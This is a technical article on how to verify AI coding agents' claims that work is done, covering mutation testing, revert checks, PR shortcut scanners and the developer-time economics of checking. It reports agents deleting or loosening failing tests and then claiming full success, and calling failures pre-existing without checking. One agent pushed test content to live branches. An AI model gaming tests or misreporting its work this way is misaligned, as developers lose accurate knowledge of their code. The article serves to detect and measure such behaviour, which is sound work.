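Agents ended 73.8% of stages with a passing test run, so a developer would usually have received an accurate report that the tests passed. But that report would have been barely more useful than no report, because those stages did only about two percentage points better than average.

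Inherited errors explain part of this, since agents rarely noticed that an earlier stage had failed. But 239 stages failed the hidden tests even though they did not follow a failed stage and the agent had tested every criterion and got a pass. In 54% of these, the main cause was wrong logic or a misread specification, and in another 24% the agent had missed a case or implemented only part of the behaviour. An agent that misunderstands a requirement will probably make the same mistake in the code and in the test, so the test will pass.

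The hidden tests were strict about details such as function names, so some of the code that failed them may have worked in other respects. The multi-stage setting is also harder than most single requests. The figures therefore don't measure how often a passing test is misleading in ordinary work.

In the same experiment, agents ended 367 stages with a failing test, and in 321 of these they said the failure was unrelated or had existed before. They had run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of the 321. A checker can settle such a claim by doing that run itself.

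An agent can also weaken the tests. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent that failed several times to repair one test, deleted it, and then reported "COMPLETED" with a 100% pass rate for the remaining tests. In another test, an agent replaced a check that a value was exactly 5 with a looser one. Comparing test counts would reveal the deletion but not the looser check.

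### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how many faults a set of tests can detect. A program makes one small change to the code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and runs the tests on this altered version, called a mutant. If any test fails, the mutant has been "killed". If every test passes, the mutant has survived, and the tests could miss a real mistake of the same kind. The program then restores the code and tries the next change.

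Floyd's *Your Tests Pass. So What?* gives the example of a function that adds two numbers and a test that checks whether 0 plus 0 is 0. The test runs every line, so a coverage tool reports 100%, but the test would also pass if the function subtracted.

Floyd then tried the method on an 822-line file in real use that had 21 passing tests. The program planted 105 faults, one at a time, and the tests caught 38. Of the 67 they missed, 49 were in code that no test ran, which an ordinary coverage report would have shown. The other 18 were on lines the tests did run.

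Most of those 18 were in a function that counted items from the past seven days. Its only test checked that the count was a whole number and not negative. When the program flipped one sign, the function searched a week into the future and returned zero, which met both conditions, so all 21 tests still passed. Floyd's agent wrote a better test, which places one item inside the seven days and requires a count of exactly one.

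Surviving mutants give an agent a useful list of what to test next because each one marks a specific gap in the tests. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) reports an experiment on four Python modules in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote tests and was then given the mutants that had survived. The tests it added killed an average of 78% of those mutants (95% confidence interval: 59% to 94%).

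There is no standard pass mark for the share of mutants killed. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (Leith, 2026) reports rates between 45% and 58% for Django and Pandas, two mature projects with mostly human-written tests. Floyd's 36% is therefore less alarming than it first looks, although Floyd and Leith used different kinds of mutant. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original code, so no test can kill them.

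A low rate can still help a reviewer decide which tests to read. Leith found five defective tests among 42 Claude-written tests with the lowest rates, and none among the 25 with the highest. The main obstacle is running time. With a five-minute test suite, 1,000 mutants take 83 hours, according to Trail of Bits' *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026). Mutating only the lines the agent changed makes the method much more practical for a pull request.

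### Reverting the fix

A simpler check tests whether the agent's new tests depend on its fix:

1. Find the tests that the agent added.
2. Restore the other source files to their state before the change.
3. Run only the added tests.
4. List every test that still passes.

A test that passes with and without the fix is no evidence that the fix did anything. The tool *unfaked* automatically looks for such tests in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript when a developer runs it with the `--deep` option. In its demonstration, an agent added five tests to a program that splits lists into pages, and three passed on the old code. One of the three checked the first page, which the old code evidently already got right.

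An agent's new tests may pass on the old code for an innocent reason, since the agent may reasonably add tests for behaviour that already worked. A failure on the old code can be misleading too. If the fix introduces a new function, any test that calls it will crash on the old code, even if the test checks nothing. When the tests import something new, *unfaked* reports that it couldn't make the comparison. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by replacing the code under test with a stub that does nothing. The agent's tests have to pass on the working code and fail on the stub.

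Two studies applied the revert check more widely and got very different results:

| Study | Tests | Result with the change reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Leith | 298 tests that Claude wrote for one tool | 288 failed, as they should (96.6%) |
| Qi and colleagues | Tests from 28 merged performance fixes by agents | In 17 fixes, all the tests still passed |

A performance fix should make a program faster without changing its results, so ordinary tests should pass on both versions and are no evidence of a speed-up. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) reran 30 merged fixes and found that nine gave no significant improvement or made the program slower. One pull request did include a speed test, which required the program to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds, but the old code already did this in about 0.04 milliseconds.

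The high rate in Leith's study also calls for some caution. Tests of new functions counted as effective if they failed on the old code, which lacked those functions, so some passed the check trivially. Five tests that Leith confirmed as defective had also failed when the change was reverted, as a good test would. The check flagged sound tests too, which made up half of those it flagged in this tool and two-thirds of those in Django. A reviewer should therefore read flagged tests before rejecting them.

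*unfaked*'s own evaluation is much smaller, covering eight commits from three repositories. The tool raised no serious false alarms, but its developer doesn't report how many bad tests it misses. Its documentation gives conflicting accounts of whether the check temporarily changes the user's files, so it is sensible to commit any work before running it.

The comparison can also guide an agent while it writes tests. The tool in *ADAPT* (2026) runs each new test on both versions of the code and accepts it only if it fails on the old one and passes on the new one. If no tests fail on the old version, the tool reports to the agent that the tests are too generic. If none pass on the new version, it reports that the agent has probably misunderstood the expected behaviour.

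### Searching pull requests for shortcuts

Swarm Orchestrator, an open-source tool by the developer Brad Kinnard, checks a pull request's diff for signs that an agent has made the checks pass without doing the work, such as weakened tests, removed assertions and ignored errors. Kinnard tested it by inserting known defects into real pull requests. The tool caught 253 of 300 (84%), according to *Catching the shortcuts AI coding agents take to look done*.

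The overall rate combines very different results for different kinds of defect. According to the release notes in devops-actions' *Falsifying Swarm Orchestrator* (2026), two of the twelve kinds, including changes that fail to fix the problem they were meant to fix, have no recognisable pattern in the code. The tool uses a language model to look for these two kinds and caught only 20 of 50 (40%), compared with 233 of 250 (93%) for the other ten. So it did worst on defects that resemble the overstated success in Yang and colleagues' study.

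An optional runtime mode executes the code. It mutates the changed lines, reruns the steps from linked bug reports and looks for changed lines that no test runs. In one pull request to trpc, eight mutants survived on lines that a later emergency fix had to change. The existing tests ran those lines but didn't check them properly.

The runtime mode also produces about 3.4 findings for each clean pull request. If one pull request in ten had a serious fault, a reviewer would have to read around 30 findings on the nine clean ones. Reading the diff alone produced far fewer false alarms, 0.11 per pull request, but that figure comes from a pilot of only 18 pull requests. Kinnard makes both kinds of finding advisory by default and concedes that the tool's accuracy on real pull requests is still low.

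### Thorough tests of the wrong answer

Kinnard's *Your AI's tests pass. That doesn't mean the code works* describes ClaimCheck, a related tool that breaks the fixed code to see whether the tests fail. Kinnard admits a more basic limit, which is that every check passes if an agent writes a solid test that requires the wrong answer.

Suppose a shop offers a discount on orders of ten or more items, but the agent misreads ten as twelve. It writes code that starts the discount at twelve, with tests for orders of eleven and twelve. The tests fail on the old code and kill every mutant that changes the threshold, and CI is green, but a customer who orders ten items still pays full price.

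Mutation testing can make this worse. Floyd points out that an agent derives the expected values for its new tests from the existing code. If that code is wrong, the tests will fail when someone fixes the error, and the mutation score will look excellent.

The correct answer has to come from somewhere other than the agent's code and tests. Kinnard suggests a bug report written by a person, which a reviewer can run against the fix. A specification can serve the same purpose. *FeatureArc* examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every criterion and passed, but its code failed the hidden tests. In 34 of them, a specification explicitly stated the first expectation that the code failed to meet, and in another 12 the specifications implied it. The agents had been given the right answer in most of these stages, so a reviewer would have had a good chance of finding the error by comparing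 the tests' expected values with the specification.

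## What checking costs in developer time, and when it pays

A reviewer who compares a test's expected values with the specification may find an error that every automated check missed, but the comparison takes time, and most reports contain no false claim. Checking uses developer time and computing resources whether or not a report is accurate. Someone has to set up and maintain the check, a machine has to run the tests or a second model, and a developer usually has to read the result. Developers also spend time dismissing false alarms.

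| Check | Setting it up | Machine time | Developer's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule requiring quoted evidence | A few lines of text, updated when commands change | A test run and some extra context | Reading the quoted lines |
| Script that matches claims to the log | A parser for each harness's log format | Very little | Reading verdicts and settling the undecidable ones |
| Stop hook that reruns the tests | A short script | A test run at each stop | None, unless it blocks wrongly or the developer waits |
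| Second model that reads the log | A prompt, tested on the team's own sessions | Thousands of tokens per report | Comparing each flag with its evidence |
| CI | Configuration that most projects already have | A build for each push | Opening the test job, comparing counts, rerunning flaky failures |

Machine time and developer time need to be counted separately, because a ten-minute test run takes ten minutes out of a developer's day only if the developer waits for it. If it runs in the background, the developer spends a few seconds reading the result, plus any time lost to the interruption.

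### Machine time

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements of machine cost. The researchers ran seven coding models with 17 checking designs on selected tasks from the benchmarks Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real open-source projects). Each cost below includes any repairs that followed the check and is given as a multiple of what the same agents cost without it.

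| Design | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench Verified | Change in tasks solved (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start to verify the work | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 | −0.3 to +5.4 |
| Gate that rejects the agent's attempt to finish | 1.60–1.76 | 1.48–1.56 | +2.1 to +6.2 |
| Review by a separate model | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 | +3.9 to +9.5 |

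The study measured how many tasks the agents solved, not how many false claims the designs caught, but it is still a good guide to their relative costs. Instructions cost almost nothing, and a separate reviewer costs much less than sending the agent back to check its own work.

The rejection gates led to a lot of extra work by the agents. When a rejection arrived as a user message, the typical agent took another 12 to 19 steps, depending on the model, compared with 4 to 6 after a request to inspect its changes. The gates appear to have made agents resume work whether or not it had a fault. A stop hook that blocks only when the tests fail should cause this extra work less often.

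Rechecking correct work can also damage it. One agent that had to recheck its work before finishing tested a deployment by pushing test content to the live branches. It left the content there and failed the task. The same model passed the task when it didn't have to recheck.

The timing of the check also matters. In a preliminary experiment in *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), checking every step raised the total cost to 2.32 times the baseline, and the agent solved 76.0% of tasks. Checking only the closing steps raised it to 1.29 times, and the agent solved 76.6%. This is encouraging for checks on success claims, which mostly run at the end.

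The price of checking with a second model depends largely on how much it reads. In *The Stop Hook That Won’t Let Claude Lie to You*, codingwithroby estimates that an evaluator prompt needs about 500 input and 50 output tokens. That costs less than a tenth of a cent at the prices quoted there for Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5, but 500 tokens can hold little more than a final message. In *LatentSift* (2026), models that judged finished coding runs averaged 19,000 to 52,000 tokens per call, or roughly 2 to 5 cents at the same input price.

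The main cost of evidence rules is the inference cost that the rules file adds. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested whole files of project instructions with Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and Jarmak puts the resulting increase in inference cost at roughly 20%. A few lines asking for a test summary should add far less, as the short instructions in Zhang and colleagues' experiment did.

### Human attention

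In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) studied the token use of 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains. They describe engineers' time as a larger cost than tokens, although their data didn't include that time. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed hardly considered money or computing costs when deciding how closely to oversee an agent. Most worked at well-funded technology firms, so a small company might be more careful with tokens.

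*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 41% of developers said they often saw agents claim completion when parts were missing or broken. Of those surveyed, 57% found uncertainty about whether output was correct and complete very or extremely demanding, and 59% said the same of reviewing code they hadn't written. Yet 83% said agents reduced their workload, so for most the burden of checking evidently didn't cancel out the benefit.

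It is hard to say how many minutes of attention a check takes. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which used screen recordings of ten developers, cautions that an open window doesn't prove anyone is reading it, and that someone can read without touching the mouse. The recorded times may therefore overstate how long developers attentively monitored an agent and understate how long they read code.

Practitioners estimate that checking takes little time. Holloran estimates that it takes five seconds to compare a quoted summary line with the CI log. Evdokimova gives manual checks for the claims "committed", "file written" and "tests pass", and says that none takes more than a minute. Neither reports timing anyone, and both know exactly where to look. The estimates also seem to leave out the time spent finding the right page and returning to the interrupted task.

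Acting on an alarm can take much longer than reading it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers felt they had to review all the code again whenever an agent fixed something, because the agent might have made unnecessary changes elsewhere. If a false alarm leads the agent to edit correct code, the developer may therefore have to do a complete second review.

### What a missed claim costs

Yang and colleagues followed 286 cases from SWE-chat in which users challenged a false claim. They counted everything that dealt directly with the disputed claim, including explanations, repairs and further checks.

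| Follow-up per case | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded response and execution time (minutes) | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32.31 |
| Further user turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Tool calls | 35.19 | 19 | 85.8 |

The mean time is more than twice the median because a minority of cases took very long. In one, the agent that had pushed to the wrong repository tried pushing again under the expected branch name, but that didn't update the pull request either. It then had to find the contributor's fork, connect to it and push the merge there.

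These minutes measure the time the agent spent responding and running tools, not human labour, and the user may have been doing something else during them. They also exclude the time between an agent's output and the user's next message, when the user would have been reading, restarting a server or typing a complaint. Of the 286 cases, 28 had incomplete timing records.

The figures also leave out any damage from claims that nobody challenged. If a developer wrongly believes that a merged pull request includes a security fix, the record contains no follow-up, but the mistake could eventually do far more harm than the loss of 12.71 minutes.

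Some of the follow-up would have been necessary even if the agent's report had been accurate. If the agent had reported that the merge hadn't reached the pull request, it would still have had to push the merge to the fork. An early check saves the time spent discovering and diagnosing the problem, but usually not the time spent fixing it.

Yang and colleagues also classified 40.28% of user messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. The share was still 30.71% without the messages that first raised the problem. The false claims may not explain the whole difference, because broken software annoys people even when the agent describes it accurately, and the researchers did not match the comparison messages for broken software.

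### A break-even rule

A check pays if the time it saves on false reports exceeds the time it takes on all reports:

p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × f × a

Here p is the share of reports that contain a false claim, r is the share of those that the check catches (its recall), and L is the developer time lost by missing one. The developer time needed to run the check once is c, the share of accurate reports that it wrongly flags is f, and the time needed to deal with each false alarm is a.

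Suppose that 30% of reports are false, the check catches 87% of them, and each one it misses wastes 12.7 minutes of developer time. The check then saves 0.30 × 0.87 × 12.7 = 3.31 minutes per report. If it raises a false alarm on 5% of accurate reports and each takes two minutes to dismiss, false alarms take 0.70 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.07 minutes per report. The check therefore saves time overall if it takes less than about 3.2 minutes of developer time per report. Using Yang and colleagues' median of 5.57 minutes instead of the mean lowers that limit to about 1.4 minutes.

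The mean is the right figure for a team that checks many reports, because the rare cases that take up a lot of developer time add to the team's total. The median shows how much time a developer would save in a typical case.

The values are illustrative, though some come from measurements. The 30% is a little below the share of false reports in Yang and colleagues' sample. The 87% is FaithDetector's recall on individual claims, but a report contains several. At FaithDetector's false-alarm rate of about 2% per accurate claim, an accurate report with six claims would have roughly a 12% chance of a false alarm if the errors were independent. The break-even point would still be above 3.1 minutes, because at two minutes each these alarms add little time.

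The rule leaves out the time developers spend reading correct alarms. Counting two minutes for each would lower the limit from 3.2 to about 2.7 minutes.

The larger problem is that L is agent time, while c may be human time. A team that cares mainly about developers' attention could count user turns instead. If each of the 4.29 further turns takes a developer one minute, the break-even point falls to about one minute of developer time per report.

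Setup time can be included in c by dividing it by the number of reports checked. An hour spent writing a hook adds 18 seconds per report if the hook checks 200 reports, but three minutes if it checks only 20, which would use up nearly the whole allowance.

The cost of tokens belongs in c too. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company where spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026. At about 44 pull requests per developer, that is roughly $19 per pull request. If Zhang and colleagues' ratios applied there, a rejection gate would add $9 to $15 per pull request, and a separate reviewing model at most about $5. If an hour of a developer's time costs $100, 3.2 minutes is worth $5.33. With one report per pull request, the reviewing model would just about pay for itself through the false claims it caught, while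 the gate would also have to improve the code to be worth its cost.

### How the stakes change the answer

The time lost to a miss matters most because it can vary by a factor of a hundred or more. The examples below use the same recall and false-alarm values as the calculation above. The four hours for a bad deployment and the two minutes for a prototype are assumptions.

| Situation | Share of false reports | Cost of a miss | Highest cost at which the check pays |
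|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 30% | 12.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Ordinary work by a more honest agent | 5% | 12.7 minutes | 27 seconds |
| Prototype that is easy to redo | 30% | 2 minutes | 27 seconds |
| Risky deployment | 30% | 4 hours | 63 minutes |
| Risky deployment by a more honest agent | 5% | 4 hours | 10 minutes |

Checking the deployment manually, by comparing the hash of the commit running in production with that of the fix, might take a minute. With these values, the check would be worthwhile even if only one deployment report in 190 were false.

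Some developers already work this way. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, unlike the one who approved every line. The participants also made a habit of handing over small tasks, which lowers L because there is less to redo when a report is false. Yang and colleagues recommend basing the depth of a check on the decision that depends on the report, and concentrating on claims that determine what gets merged or deployed.

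By the same rule, a five-second comparison with CI is worth the time in ordinary work if it catches at least about 4% of false reports, while a one-minute check has to catch 28%. At most 10% of the admitted false claims in Yang and colleagues' classification were the kind that log matching is designed to catch. If that share held for reports generally, the five-second comparison would be worth the time and the one-minute check would not. The true share may well be higher, because users rarely notice stale runs.

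A noisy check can take more developer time than it saves, even if it is free to run. Swarm Orchestrator's runtime mode produces about 3.4 findings per clean pull request. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take an average of 4.8 minutes per report, which is more than a perfect detector would save in ordinary work. The same noise would be tolerable for a risky deployment.

In ordinary work, a developer who waits for a ten-minute test suite before accepting each report spends three times as much time as the check saves.

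### When reviewers are the bottleneck

A minute of a reviewer's time may cost a company more than the reviewer is paid for it. In June 2025, the company in He and colleagues' study told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

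The company coped mostly by reviewing less by hand. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author. This is waiting time, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading.

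He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers can only undo faulty changes if they notice the faults. The study also covers only one company, which adopted AI enthusiastically and did not limit spending on the tools.

In such a company, time spent on a false alarm leaves less time for other reviews. If a reviewer's minute is worth two of the author's, the most time the reviewer can justify spending on each report in ordinary work falls from 3.2 minutes to 1.6. Longer reports with more quoted evidence could make matters worse if reviewers start to skim. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) lists as an open question how much information users can take in before their judgement suffers.

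A team can save reviewers time by sending flags back to the agent before anyone reads the report. False alarms then use mostly machine time, though the agent may make needless edits in response. Yang and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment to measure how many interruptions and false alarms this kind of feedback causes and how much delay it adds.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that human review is no longer worth the time it takes. It cites an estimate that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and argues that they will have fewer defects to find as agents improve. It also calls agents' reviews deterministic, which overstates their consistency. For example, the model that judged OverclaimBench's reports judged each run eight times, and its verdicts differed in about 9% of runs.

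The argument seems partly right under the break-even rule. Suppose 30% of reports are false, and an automated check with 87% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate examines all of them. About 5.5% of the reports it passes are still false. A person who could catch all of these would save only 42 seconds per report in ordinary work, which is less time than a careful reading takes. When a miss wastes four hours, the same person would save about 13 minutes per report, so human review would still be worthwhile for deployments. Both figures assume that the person can find what the check missed, which is unlikely if the person relies on the same log.
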